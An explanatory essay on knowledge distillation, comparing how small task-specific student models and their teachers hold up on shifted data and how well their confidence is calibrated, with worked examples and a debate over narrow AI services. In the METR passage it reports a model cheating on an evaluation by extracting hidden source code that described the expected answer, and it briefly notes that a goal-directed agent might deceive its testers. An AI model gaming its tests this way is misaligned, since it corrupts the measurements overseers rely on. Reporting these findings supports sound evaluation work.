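# Out-of-distribution robustness and calibration of distilled student models compared with their teachers

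## Teachers, students, shifted data and calibration

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Developers usually use it because a large model can learn more from a body of data than a small one, but is slow and expensive to run for every user. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and standard form, though Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed a large ensemble of models into a single small one.

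Developers often distil a small model for one narrow job, such as sorting a company's incoming e-mail into a dozen categories, and deploy it only for that job. Such a model is a task-specific student. Its developer will test it on e-mails much like the ones it learned from, but customers will eventually send e-mails that differ from those.

### The loss and the temperature

A classifier gives a probability to each possible answer, and most of what a teacher can pass on is in the probabilities of the answers it ranks below the top. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". The correct label doesn't contain this information about which classes resemble each other. Distillation therefore trains the student on the teacher's full list of probabilities,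 called a "soft target", usually in combination with the correct label.

For one input with correct label y, write t for the teacher's probabilities and s for the student's. Training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = (1 − λ) × CE(y, s) + λ × KL(t ‖ s)

which is the form that Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, use. The first term, cross-entropy, is −log s(y). It is zero when the student puts all its probability on the correct answer and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, the sum over all answers k of t(k) × log[t(k)/s(k)]. It is zero only when the two lists are identical. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the teacher drops out and the student trains in the ordinary way. At λ = 1 the student only imitates, and the developer needs no labels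 at all.

If both terms of the formula use the same probabilities, the loss is lowest when the student's output is a weighted average of the label and the teacher's output, with weights 1 − λ and λ. If λ = 0.5 and the teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7, the ideal student gives it 0.85. If the teacher instead gives the correct answer 0.3 and one wrong answer 0.7, the ideal student gives them 0.65 and 0.35. The target therefore includes both the teacher's uncertainty and its mistakes, diluted by the label. The formula applies only to the transfer set, the inputs on which the student trains to imitate the teacher. On other inputs, the student's behaviour depends on how its architecture and earlier training extend what it learned.

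There is a practical difficulty with the second term. It weights each answer by the teacher's probability, so when the teacher is nearly certain, the interesting small probabilities hardly affect the loss. Temperature is the remedy. A network first computes a raw score z for each answer, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of answer i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

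T is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution without changing the order of the classes. Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.997, 0.0025 and 0.0001. At T = 4 they are about 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08, so confusing trucks with carrots adds noticeably to the student's loss. Hinton and colleagues apply the same raised temperature to teacher and student during training, then set the student's back to 1. They keep the label term at T = 1, so the simple blend above no longer holds exactly. Because the gradients from the soft targets shrink in proportion to 1/T², they also multiply the soft-target term by T², which keeps the balance between label and teacher roughly steady as T varies. At very high temperatures, training matches the two models' logits directly, provided each set of logits has a mean of zero. At lower temperatures,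 it largely ignores classes with very low teacher logits.

### Imitating text instead of probabilities

A language model produces a probability distribution over its vocabulary for each token, or word fragment. A developer with access to these distributions can apply the loss above at each position, but developers often lack that access. *StatLLaMA* (2026) points out that a closed commercial model typically returns text through an interface without exposing its logits.

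Alternatively, the student can imitate the teacher's text. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) do this for machine translation by training a teacher, having it translate the training set, and training the student on those translations as if they were correct. In principle, the student should match the teacher's probabilities over all possible output sentences, but the number of sentences grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush therefore replace this distribution with a single high-probability sentence, which they find with beam search, extending several promising candidates in parallel. For German–English, the teacher assigned an average probability of 1.3% to the sentence found by the simplest version of this search.

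Training a student on the teacher's preferred answers instead of its probabilities can hide the teacher's uncertainty. For example, a teacher might assign probabilities of 60% and 40% to two categories for a certain kind of e-mail. A student trained to match probabilities receives that split, while one trained on the preferred answer receives the first category every time, with no sign that the decision was close. Sampling several answers for each input would restore the split as frequencies in the training data, but would require a larger training set.

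de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2026), in *KD4MT*, a survey of distillation in machine translation, call the two approaches soft and hard distillation, and add the matching of internal features, where the student learns to reproduce the activations of the teacher's intermediate layers. They also note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is asymmetric. KL(t ‖ s) comes down hard on a student that gives almost no probability to an answer the teacher rates as likely. The reverse, KL(s ‖ t), penalises a student for favouring answers the teacher rates as unlikely. The reverse form is common in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token, so that the student gets corrections on its own output as well as examples of the teacher's.

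### Three comparisons that answer different questions

A task-specific student usually differs from its teacher in several ways: it is smaller, it learned by imitation, and it trained on one task. If it fails on unfamiliar inputs where the teacher succeeds, comparing them does not reveal which difference was responsible.

An operator can compare a student with its teacher to learn what changes for users when the small model takes over. The comparison must distinguish accuracy from fidelity, the rate at which the student's predictions agree with the teacher's, whether or not either is right.

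Testing whether imitation itself helped or harmed the student requires a same-size control that learns the task without a teacher, in effect the student at λ = 0. Kim and Rush include such a baseline, and Hinton and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with and without soft targets. The comparison is fair only if the control starts from the same weights, sees the same inputs and trains for as long as the student. These conditions are easy to violate. For example, when the transfer set includes unlabelled inputs, the student can learn from them but the control cannot, so any advantage may come from the extra data.

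A developer who has chosen a small model must still decide whether to train it for one task or many. Comparing the two approaches at a fixed model size shows the effect of narrow training. Researchers make a similar comparison when they study general vision models before and after fine-tuning on one task. They often measure effective robustness, which is accuracy on unfamiliar data beyond what accuracy on familiar data would predict.

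Invented figures show how far the answers can come apart. Suppose that on unfamiliar e-mails:

- the teacher sorts 80% correctly;
- the task-specific student sorts 70%;
- the same-size control sorts 66%;
- a model of the student's size, distilled from the same teacher on many tasks, sorts 75%.

The operator who replaces the teacher with the small model loses ten points, from 80 to 70. Five of those points are associated with narrow training, and the other five with size and whatever else separates the teacher from the broad student. Distillation is the only factor that helped in this example, raising the small model four points above the control. Someone who saw only the 80 and the 70 might well blame distillation for the loss.

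Size and distillation can be separated in practice as well as in principle. In almost half of the 105 papers that de Gibert and colleagues surveyed, the teacher and student have the same number of parameters. In one experiment, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varies teacher size and student size independently, includes same-size pairs, and holds the amount of training text constant for both models. This design lets a reader attribute an effect to size with some confidence, which a single teacher-student pair does not allow.

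### Two ways for data to shift

In-distribution inputs come from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. Kannangara and Dutta define OOD accuracy as the expected share of correct predictions on such a shifted distribution. The definition does not specify how the new distribution differs, which matters because a model can handle one kind of shift and fail badly on another.

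*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. Both involve features that do not determine an input's label, such as the drawing style in a picture of a dog, rather than features that do, such as the dog's shape.

Diversity shift occurs when test inputs show styles or conditions that were absent from training. For example, a student trained to recognise dogs and horses in photographs might be tested on cartoons, which have flat colours and heavy outlines that no training picture had. Correlation shift occurs when a cue that went with the label in training no longer does so at test time. Such a cue is called a shortcut. The usual example is a set of handwritten digits in red and green, where colour goes with the label in training but the colours are reversed at test time. Red digits and green digits both appeared in training, so only the relationship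 between colour and label has changed.

Ye and colleagues turn the distinction into two quantities. Let p and q be the training and test distributions of a feature z that does not determine the label. Over the values of z that occur in only one of the two environments,

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz

and over the values that occur in both,

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

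Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. The square root in correlation shift keeps features that are rare in one environment from dominating the measure. If the training set has only photographs, the test set has only cartoons, and the feature is drawing style, the two distributions do not overlap and the diversity shift is 1. For the digits, suppose there are two labels, and half the pictures are red and half green in both environments. Red goes with the first label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test time, and the reverse holds for green. The diversity shift is then 0 and the correlation shift is 0.8. A classifier that had learned only the colour would be right 90% of the time on the training set and 10% on the test set.

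*ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) applies the same two definitions to distillation. It illustrates one with photographs and cartoons, and the other with digits whose colours are reversed. The e-mail sorter could meet both kinds of shift. Customers may begin to write in a chatty style that the training e-mails lacked, or a product name that used to appear almost only in complaints may begin to appear in praise.

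First, the definitions assume that every input still has a correct answer under the same labelling rule. An out-of-scope input, such as a legal threat sent to a sorter with no category for one, breaks that assumption because every available answer is wrong. The useful response is deferral, which means passing the message to a larger model or a person. Second, in distillation, an input can be unfamiliar to the student but not to the teacher. Chatty e-mails may be new to the student but ordinary for a teacher trained on much of the web, so a test on them would compare a model outside its training distribution with one still inside its own. Hinton and colleagues deliberately created a small case of this when they removed every 3 from the transfer set of a digit classifier whose teacher had trained on all ten digits.

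### Confidence and its errors

Deferral requires a usable signal of the model's uncertainty. This is usually its confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. For a classifier, confidence is normally the largest softmax probability. Researchers can also ask a language model to state its confidence as a number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models state a probability between 0 and 1 for each option of a multiple-choice question, and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1. Computed and stated confidence are different measurements, and a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

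Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with how often the model is right. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a hundred predictions at a confidence of 0.8 should include eighty correct ones. The most common summary of the error is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

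ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose the e-mail sorter makes 1,000 predictions on familiar e-mails and then 1,000 on unfamiliar ones. Each set of predictions falls into the same two bins, and the sorter's confidence is the same both times.

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 600 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
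| Low confidence | 400 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.798 | 0.66 |

On familiar e-mails the ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052. On unfamiliar ones it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.19. The model is much worse calibrated on the unfamiliar e-mails, although it reports the same confidence on both. Calibration depends on the data as well as the model, so a low ECE on one dataset does not guarantee a low ECE on another.

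ECE takes absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, use the term "overconfidence gap" for mean confidence minus accuracy, which keeps the sign. In the example, the gap is 0.85 − 0.798 = 0.052 and then 0.85 − 0.66 = 0.19, equal to the ECE both times because the model is overconfident in both bins. If the low-confidence bin had an accuracy of 0.73 and the other stayed at 0.93, one bin would be overconfident and the other underconfident by offsetting amounts, so the gap would be zero but the ECE would be 0.024. For this reason, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recommends looking at the signed gap group by group.

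The same altered example shows a weakness of ECE. If all 1,000 predictions go into one bin, the two errors cancel before the absolute value is taken, so the ECE falls from 0.024 to zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that, in general, binning predictions can hide calibration error but never adds any. ECE figures from papers that use different bins may therefore not be comparable.

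The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. Take predictions with confidence c, of which a share a is correct. The correct ones each cost (1 − c)² and the wrong ones c², and the average works out at

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right measures miscalibration and is zero when c equals a. A model therefore minimises its expected score by reporting its true chance of being right, the property that makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists the lack of this property among the faults of ECE. A model that gave every e-mail a confidence of 0.798 would have an ECE of zero on the familiar set, but its confidence would not help decide which e-mails to defer.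 Its Brier score would be 0.161. If each prediction's confidence equals the mean for its bin, the sorter in the table scores a better 0.139 despite its miscalibration, because its confidence separates safer predictions from riskier ones.

But the Brier score is harder to interpret, because its second part, a(1 − a), depends only on accuracy. On the unfamiliar e-mails, the sorter's score rises from 0.139 to about 0.234. Only 0.034 of that rise comes from miscalibration, and the rest comes from the extra mistakes. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) warns that a complex model can get a good score through high accuracy instead of good calibration. The teacher is usually more accurate than the student, so a worse Brier score for the student does not by itself show that its confidence is less trustworthy. It is safest to read the score alongside the ECE and the overconfidence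 gap.

Suppose the operator defers every e-mail in the low-confidence bin and lets the sorter handle the rest. The sorter gets 42 of the 600 familiar e-mails it handles wrong, and 120 of the 600 unfamiliar ones. The share of deferred messages (40%) and the average confidence are the same in both cases, so an operator who watches only those two numbers would not notice the extra errors until someone checked the answers.

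Is a small student model that learned one task by imitating a teacher more brittle, worse calibrated or less predictable than that teacher on inputs unlike the student's training data? If so, does having a narrow task still make the service easier to test, or does it only move the failures to inputs that nobody tests?

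## The case that narrow students are easier to test and predict

Many engineers would say that a narrow task makes a service easier to test, because a tester can cover a small job far more thoroughly than a large one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies this view to very advanced AI, which other writers had pictured as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler argues that developers could get the same capabilities from many services, each performing a bounded task for a client using limited time and resources. Large services would call on smaller ones, as in ordinary software, where engineers define a component by its function and interface.

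Such a structure helps testers because they can examine each component separately, in several test environments, and reuse it once it has proved stable. Drexler argues that the results become ambiguous if the same function is part of an agent with its own goals, since the agent may have an incentive to deceive. He also separates the product from the process of improving it, in which developers collect data from many copies in use, build an upgrade centrally, and test it before release.

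Drexler also argues that a developer who optimises for cost will remove off-task abilities, because they use memory and computation. Just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system won't plan a vehicle's route. He accepts that a network's inner workings may stay opaque and that the edges of its competence are fuzzy, but he expects abilities far from its task to be "reliably absent". He lists distillation among the ways to constrain a system from outside, as a means of limiting how much information it holds.

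This claim fits today's student language models less well than the testing argument does. Developers usually start from a small model already trained on a broad range of text, and training it to sort e-mail does not reliably erase its other abilities. Narrow training can even change a model's behaviour on unrelated requests. A student that does lack other abilities can still mishandle an unusual input. For example, an e-mail sorter that can't plan a route will still put a legal threat into one of its dozen categories.

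### Small models inside agents

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from NVIDIA, Belcak and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to current AI agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model to choose tools, fill in parameters or summarise documents. Developers write careful prompts to restrict a general model to a small part of its abilities, and Belcak and colleagues argue that a small model fine-tuned for those prompts would do the same work. They count most models under 10 billion parameters as small, and estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

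The argument about predictability is mostly about format. The code that receives a model's reply needs a fixed structure, and a general model that has learned many formats will occasionally return the wrong one. A small model trained on a single format should make this mistake less often, which matters a good deal to programmers but doesn't make the content of the answer correct.

They also describe how to switch from a large model to small ones. The developer logs the agent's calls to the large model, removes sensitive data, and groups the requests into recurring tasks. With 10,000 to 100,000 examples, the developer can then fine-tune a small model for each task, sometimes by distillation from the large one, and periodically retrain the models and the router that chooses between them. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends using small models by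 default and large ones for exceptions such as safety-critical judgement.

This recipe helps robustness in one respect, because the transfer set comes from the service's own traffic and the student therefore starts with training data close to the inputs it will receive. The match is imperfect, though. Belcak and colleagues suggest automatically paraphrasing confidential inputs to disguise names and numbers, so the student would train on altered text but receive unaltered text in use. Usage also changes over time, which is why the student needs periodic retraining.

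The paper answers the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. It argues that scaling studies leave out cheap fine-tuning, which can make a small model reliable enough for the task, and that agents break problems into subtasks so simple that broad understanding contributes little. These replies are reasonable for familiar requests. However, the supporting evidence consists largely of benchmark scores for small models in general, which reveal little about how a specialised student handles unfamiliar inputs.

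### Operational design domains

In SAE International's standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which it is meant to work. These can include types of road, weather, time of day and the presence of certain traffic features. A manufacturer might limit a system to marked motorways, in daylight, without heavy rain. Under the standard, when the car leaves those conditions, a Level 3 system asks a person to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state without help.

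The operator of the e-mail sorter might specify text-only messages in English or German, under 1,000 words, about one of ten current products, making one of twelve kinds of request. The operator of a factory's vision service might specify one camera model, fixed lighting and distance, and three named parts on a clean conveyor belt. Each operator would defer any other input.

Keeping inputs in scope is easier for the factory, because it can control the lighting and decide what goes on the belt. Ordinary software can check an e-mail's length and attachments, but telling whether the message makes one of twelve kinds of request requires interpreting its meaning, which is close to the sorter's own job. The operator may therefore need a second fallible model to detect out-of-scope inputs. An agent that generates its own requests falls in between, since its code fixes the template but documents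 and users supply the contents.

### From a narrow domain to a testable service

A narrow student can be tested more densely than a general assistant because there are fewer combinations of inputs to cover. In an invented example, a student that handles e-mails in two languages, three bands of length, ten products and twelve kinds of request has 720 combinations to test. Twenty test e-mails for each makes 14,400, which a company could collect and label. A general assistant that handles 50 languages, the same three bands of length, 1,000 subjects and 500 kinds of request has 75 million combinations, too many for people to check even one test of each.

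Dense sampling works only if the operator has divided the space by the features that affect the student's answers. If the sorter relies on a shortcut that works on the test e-mails, it will probably also pass on twenty more in every combination. Sample-size bounds don't solve this, because they assume that test and live e-mails come from the same distribution.

The operator can also restrict the model to a fixed set of outputs. A classifier that can return only twelve labels can't invent a refund policy or insult a customer, and the operator can work out the consequences of each wrong label in advance. But if no label fits and the model has no option to defer, it must return a wrong one, and the receiving software will accept it because the format is valid.

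Narrow components should also make failures easier to trace. If refund requests start going to the sales team, an engineer can inspect the sorter without searching through a whole general-purpose system. But errors can still spread. Five components in a row, each right 98% of the time, will all be right only about 90% of the time if their errors are independent. Students of the same teacher may well share its mistakes, so a second student is a poor check on the first. In Drexler's scheme, services criticise and test one another, and he says that such checks depend on diversity among the systems.

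The last advantage is that the operator can check a new version of the student for regressions before replacing the old one. A regression test runs both versions on the same inputs and looks for answers that have become worse. Suppose accuracy on the 14,400 test e-mails rises from 94% to 95%, a net gain of 144 correct answers. The new version might have corrected 344 mistakes and introduced 200 others, and the operator can read those 200 before release. Belcak and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few GPU-hours, so the operator may have time to correct the faults and test again the next day. However, the operator has to update the test set as the service changes, because even a perfect comparison on last year's e-mails can miss a fault that affects only this year's product.

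Above all, live inputs must stay inside the stated domain. Suppose the sorter is wrong on 5% of e-mails within it. If a tenth of live messages fall outside and the sorter mislabels all of them, its overall error rate is 14.5%, even though the 5% figure is still correct for the domain. A narrower domain is easier to test, but it also excludes more of the inputs a model could receive. The case is strongest for a service whose operator controls the inputs, like the factory, and weakest for one that accepts whatever the public sends.

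### Whether large jobs divide into narrow ones

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo doubts that the narrow services in Drexler's model can be both safe and competitive. He thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. His example is writing the essay itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. He also notes that end-to-end training, in which a system learns its own internal organisation, often outperforms designs whose parts people have specified. If many services need the same abilities, merging them may be more efficient.

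Drexler partly answers this by treating coordination as one more service, and he expects complex services to be "neither atomized nor monolithic". Ngo replies that a coordinator would need broad knowledge and might have to carry out plans over long periods, which would make it hard to bound. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services too, in which case they disagree about whether such a system could compete. Drexler concedes that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that interactions among services may produce unwanted behaviour. Belcak and colleagues answer more practically that agents already break problems into parts, and that a large model can direct the work while small ones carry out each part.

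Ngo was writing about superhuman systems, and his objection applies much less to an e-mail sorter, whose job is already separate, but it can still apply on a small scale. A customer may write, "Same problem as last time, but now I want my money back." A sorter that sees one message at a time lacks the information it needs, even if it did well on single messages in testing. The operator can give it the whole conversation, but then the input space grows and the tests cover it more sparsely. An operator who finds good task boundaries can reduce this conflict.

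### When general systems outrun their tests

A newer argument for narrowness is that the strongest general models are hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. Evaluators run the model six times on each task, fit a curve relating success to human working time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

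When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. The times people took were also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) reported that one way of correcting for this uncertainty would reduce frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

Cheating also made the models harder to evaluate. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated such attempts. A sorter that receives an e-mail and returns a label has no comparable opportunity to explore its test environment.

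The 16-hour ceiling applies to the older suite. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tasks extend the test, but general systems are still hard to measure, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Some of the new tasks need human judges. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored these evaluations found none of them useful. The e-mail operator, by contrast, can write an answer key in advance.

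The operator can also test for higher reliability. METR does not report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, including very short ones. A narrow service often has many such short tasks.

But METR's difficulties are a reason to narrow the task much more than a reason to use a small student. A company that uses a large teacher only to sort e-mail does not need to know the teacher's time horizon. It can restrict the teacher to the same twelve labels, run the same 14,400 test e-mails, and defer the same out-of-scope messages. The student still costs less to test repeatedly, and a company that holds the weights can keep them fixed between tests, whereas the provider of a hosted model may change or withdraw it. Whether these advantages justify replacing the teacher depends on how much worse the student does on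 e-mails that the tests left out.

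## The case that a student matches its teacher only where it was trained

Two models can give the same answer to every test e-mail while relying on different features of the message. They will start to disagree when those features stop appearing together. This is the main reason to expect trouble from a distilled student on unfamiliar inputs. One view, which could be called the brittleness view, is that a narrow student keeps its teacher's test score but loses its robustness, because copying answers does not teach a small model to reach them the way the teacher does. Another, the coverage view, is that the loss comes from a narrow transfer set, and the developer can repair it by training the student on a wider range of inputs.

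A paper by Kannangara and Dutta can support both views. They observe that the gap between teacher and student is much larger on out-of-distribution data than on familiar data, but their remedy starts by adding paraphrases to the transfer set. The dispute is largely about how much such remedies can narrow the gap.

### How a shortcut survives distillation

The distillation loss covers only the transfer set, so a student that reproduces the teacher's probabilities there has an imitation loss of zero, however it behaves on other inputs. Many functions besides the teacher's meet that condition.

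Training determines which of these functions the student learns, and neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the target, a tendency called simplicity bias. A product name, for example, is easier to detect than a customer's tone. A small network may also lack the capacity to learn a subtle rule well, in which case the simple cue is the best it can do.

The teacher's soft labels don't necessarily correct this, because they give the teacher's confidence in each answer but not the features behind it. If an e-mail's product name and tone both suggest a complaint, a probability of 0.99 for "complaint" is consistent with either rule. The teacher's rule is clear only from e-mails where the name and tone suggest different answers.

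Suppose a teacher model labels customer e-mails as complaint or praise. It judges by tone and is always right, with a confidence of 0.99. The transfer set contains 10,000 e-mails. In 9,800 of them the product name points to the correct label, because customers mostly complain about one product and praise the other. In the remaining 200 it points to the wrong label. A student that looks only at the name is right 98% of the time, and will score about the same on any held-out sample of the same mail. Later, each product starts to receive equal numbers of complaints and praise, so the name no longer helps predict the label. On a balanced test the student now scores 50%, while the teacher still scores 100%. The student's confidence doesn't change, because the names look the same as before.

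The student doesn't have to learn the name, however. A student that sees only the name fits the transfer set best by giving the label the name suggests a probability of about 0.97. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher is then about 0.009 on each of the 9,800 ordinary e-mails and 3.4 on each of the 200 exceptions, so 2% of the e-mails account for 89% of the loss. That is a strong signal, and a student able to judge tone should eventually learn to do so. Without those 200 e-mails, the signal disappears, because a student that goes by name and one that goes by tone would both match the teacher perfectly.

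A real teacher's probabilities also contain a weaker clue. The teacher might give a furious e-mail 0.99 and a mildly annoyed one 0.9, and a student that sees only the name can't reproduce the difference. But if the two kinds of e-mail are equally common, this adds only about 0.02 per e-mail to the student's loss.

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, set up a similar case with photographs. Their teachers could recognise the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, and their students only had to tell five kinds of wading bird apart. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the training photos, always the same digit for the same kind of bird, and pasted digits at random into the test photos.

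Without digits, the three students that imitated only the teachers' outputs scored between 90% and 92%. With a digit in every training photo, they scored 46%, 32% and 24%, where guessing would give 20%. All three teachers stayed above 97%. Every digit in the training photos matched the bird, as in the toy example without its 200 exceptions. When only half the training photos had digits, the students scored between 63% and 84%, but that test was easier because half its photos had no digits either.

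The experiment shows that a student can learn a shortcut from the transfer set even when its teacher is good. Distillation may not be the cause, because the same small networks might have learned the digits just as readily from the same photos without a teacher. Chormai and colleagues did not test this.

### Incomplete imitation on familiar inputs

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a student often doesn't match its teacher even on the transfer set. The argument so far has assumed that it does. The study began with an easy case, in which a small digit-recognition network taught an identical network. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of the test set.

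The next experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, again with a student of the same architecture as its teacher. Even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the transfer set, the two models agreed on fewer than 80% of test photos. Lack of capacity can't explain this, since a student with the teacher's weights would agree with it on every photo.

A student may disagree with its teacher because it was not trained on the right inputs. To test this, Stanton and colleagues distilled an ensemble of five networks into one, and tried rotating the training images, changing their colours, blending them together, and adding new ones. The best combination reached 86% agreement with the ensemble. Using ordinary images and raising the temperature from 1 to 4 gave 84.5%. Adding random noise or photos of house numbers made the student worse on every measure.

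Stanton and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was optimisation. A perfect solution existed, but ordinary training did not find it. When the training images were heavily altered, a student identical in design to its teacher agreed with it on only about 60% of them. In a smaller network, extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%. They also tried starting the student part of the way from random weights to the teacher's weights. Starting a quarter of the way was not enough, but starting three-eighths of the way brought agreement to nearly 100%.

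However, a student can disagree with its teacher often and still be accurate. When the transfer set was small, the CIFAR-100 student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree. Adding synthetic images then raised agreement and lowered accuracy. In the experiments with the smaller network, the teacher was wrong on about 29.5% of test photos and the student disagreed with it on about 23%, so in principle every disagreement could have been on a photo the teacher got wrong.

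High agreement can be equally misleading, because two accurate models agree largely by both being right. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three unrelated models whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, the 55% that both get right and the 5% that both get wrong. The middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%, although neither learned from the other. To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues also measured how well a student agreed with a teacher it had never imitated, and often found nearly the same agreement as with its own teacher.

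Later studies also find that students don't fully agree with their teachers, but differ on how much this matters. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement between teachers and students of the same design was always below 100%, but the students that agreed more gained more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. On two sets of arithmetic problems, the correlation was negative.

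These results partly support the brittleness view. If a student doesn't reproduce its teacher's function even on its own training images, an operator can't assume that it inherits any other property of the teacher, such as robustness. But Stanton and colleagues measured agreement on in-distribution data, so their figures don't show whether students diverge further when the data shift.

### Distillation as function matching

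The best results for the coverage view come from Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*. They treat the teacher and the student as two functions and try to make them match at as many points as possible. They therefore give both models exactly the same crop of each image, blend pairs of images in random proportions to create inputs outside the original data, and train for far longer than usual.

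An image that blends a cat and a dog has no correct label, which makes it an awkward training example in ordinary learning. Distillation can still use it, because the teacher produces some output for the image and the student can match that output.

Computing the teacher's outputs once and reusing them saves a lot of computation, but Beyer and colleagues found that on small datasets it produced a less accurate student, despite a much lower training loss. Such a student matches its teacher on the images it trained on but not on new images, even when those come from the same source.

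With all three choices in place, the student needed about a tenth of the teacher's computation. It eventually matched the teacher's accuracy on four photo datasets (flowers, pets, food and scenes), and did not overfit even after a million passes through the data. On ImageNet, it reached 82.3% accuracy after 9,600 passes, compared with 83.0% for the teacher.

Beyer and colleagues took function matching further by distilling a pet classifier without any pictures of pets. They had the teacher assign probabilities for cat and dog breeds to photographs of food, and trained the student to match them. The student then classified real pets with roughly 30% accuracy, while guessing among the 37 breeds would give less than 3%. When they used ImageNet photos, some of which resemble the pet photos, the results came close to those from the pet photos themselves, though training sometimes had to last even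 longer.

Other work also finds that a student can learn a surprising amount from its teacher through inputs unlike those it will be tested on. Hinton and colleagues' student recognised most of the 3s in the test set even though its transfer set contained none. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) argues that noise, synthetic images or unrelated photos can serve as a transfer set, provided that the teacher's answers to them are spread evenly over its classes. *The Augmented Image Prior* (2021) distils a 1,000-class classifier from altered versions of a single image. However, *Mosaicking to Distill* (2021) points out that the student may never learn what the teacher knows about an important pattern if the substitute images lack it.

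The findings of Beyer and colleagues are compatible with those of Stanton and colleagues, because Beyer's group measured accuracy and Stanton's was mainly interested in agreement between student and teacher. Both groups found that inputs from the task itself work best. Beyer's group did not test its students on shifted data either. Its results show that long training on a broad range of inputs can close the gap with the teacher on familiar photos, but they leave open whether it can do so on cartoons.

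*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) reports that distillation on ordinary ImageNet photos generally increased how often students agreed with their teachers on altered versions of the photos that neither had trained on. For one pair of models, agreement on images reduced to their edges rose from 12% to at least 30% with some distillation methods. Imitation therefore carries over to unfamiliar inputs to some extent, but a student that disagrees with its teacher on most of them is a poor substitute for it.

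### What broader data repaired

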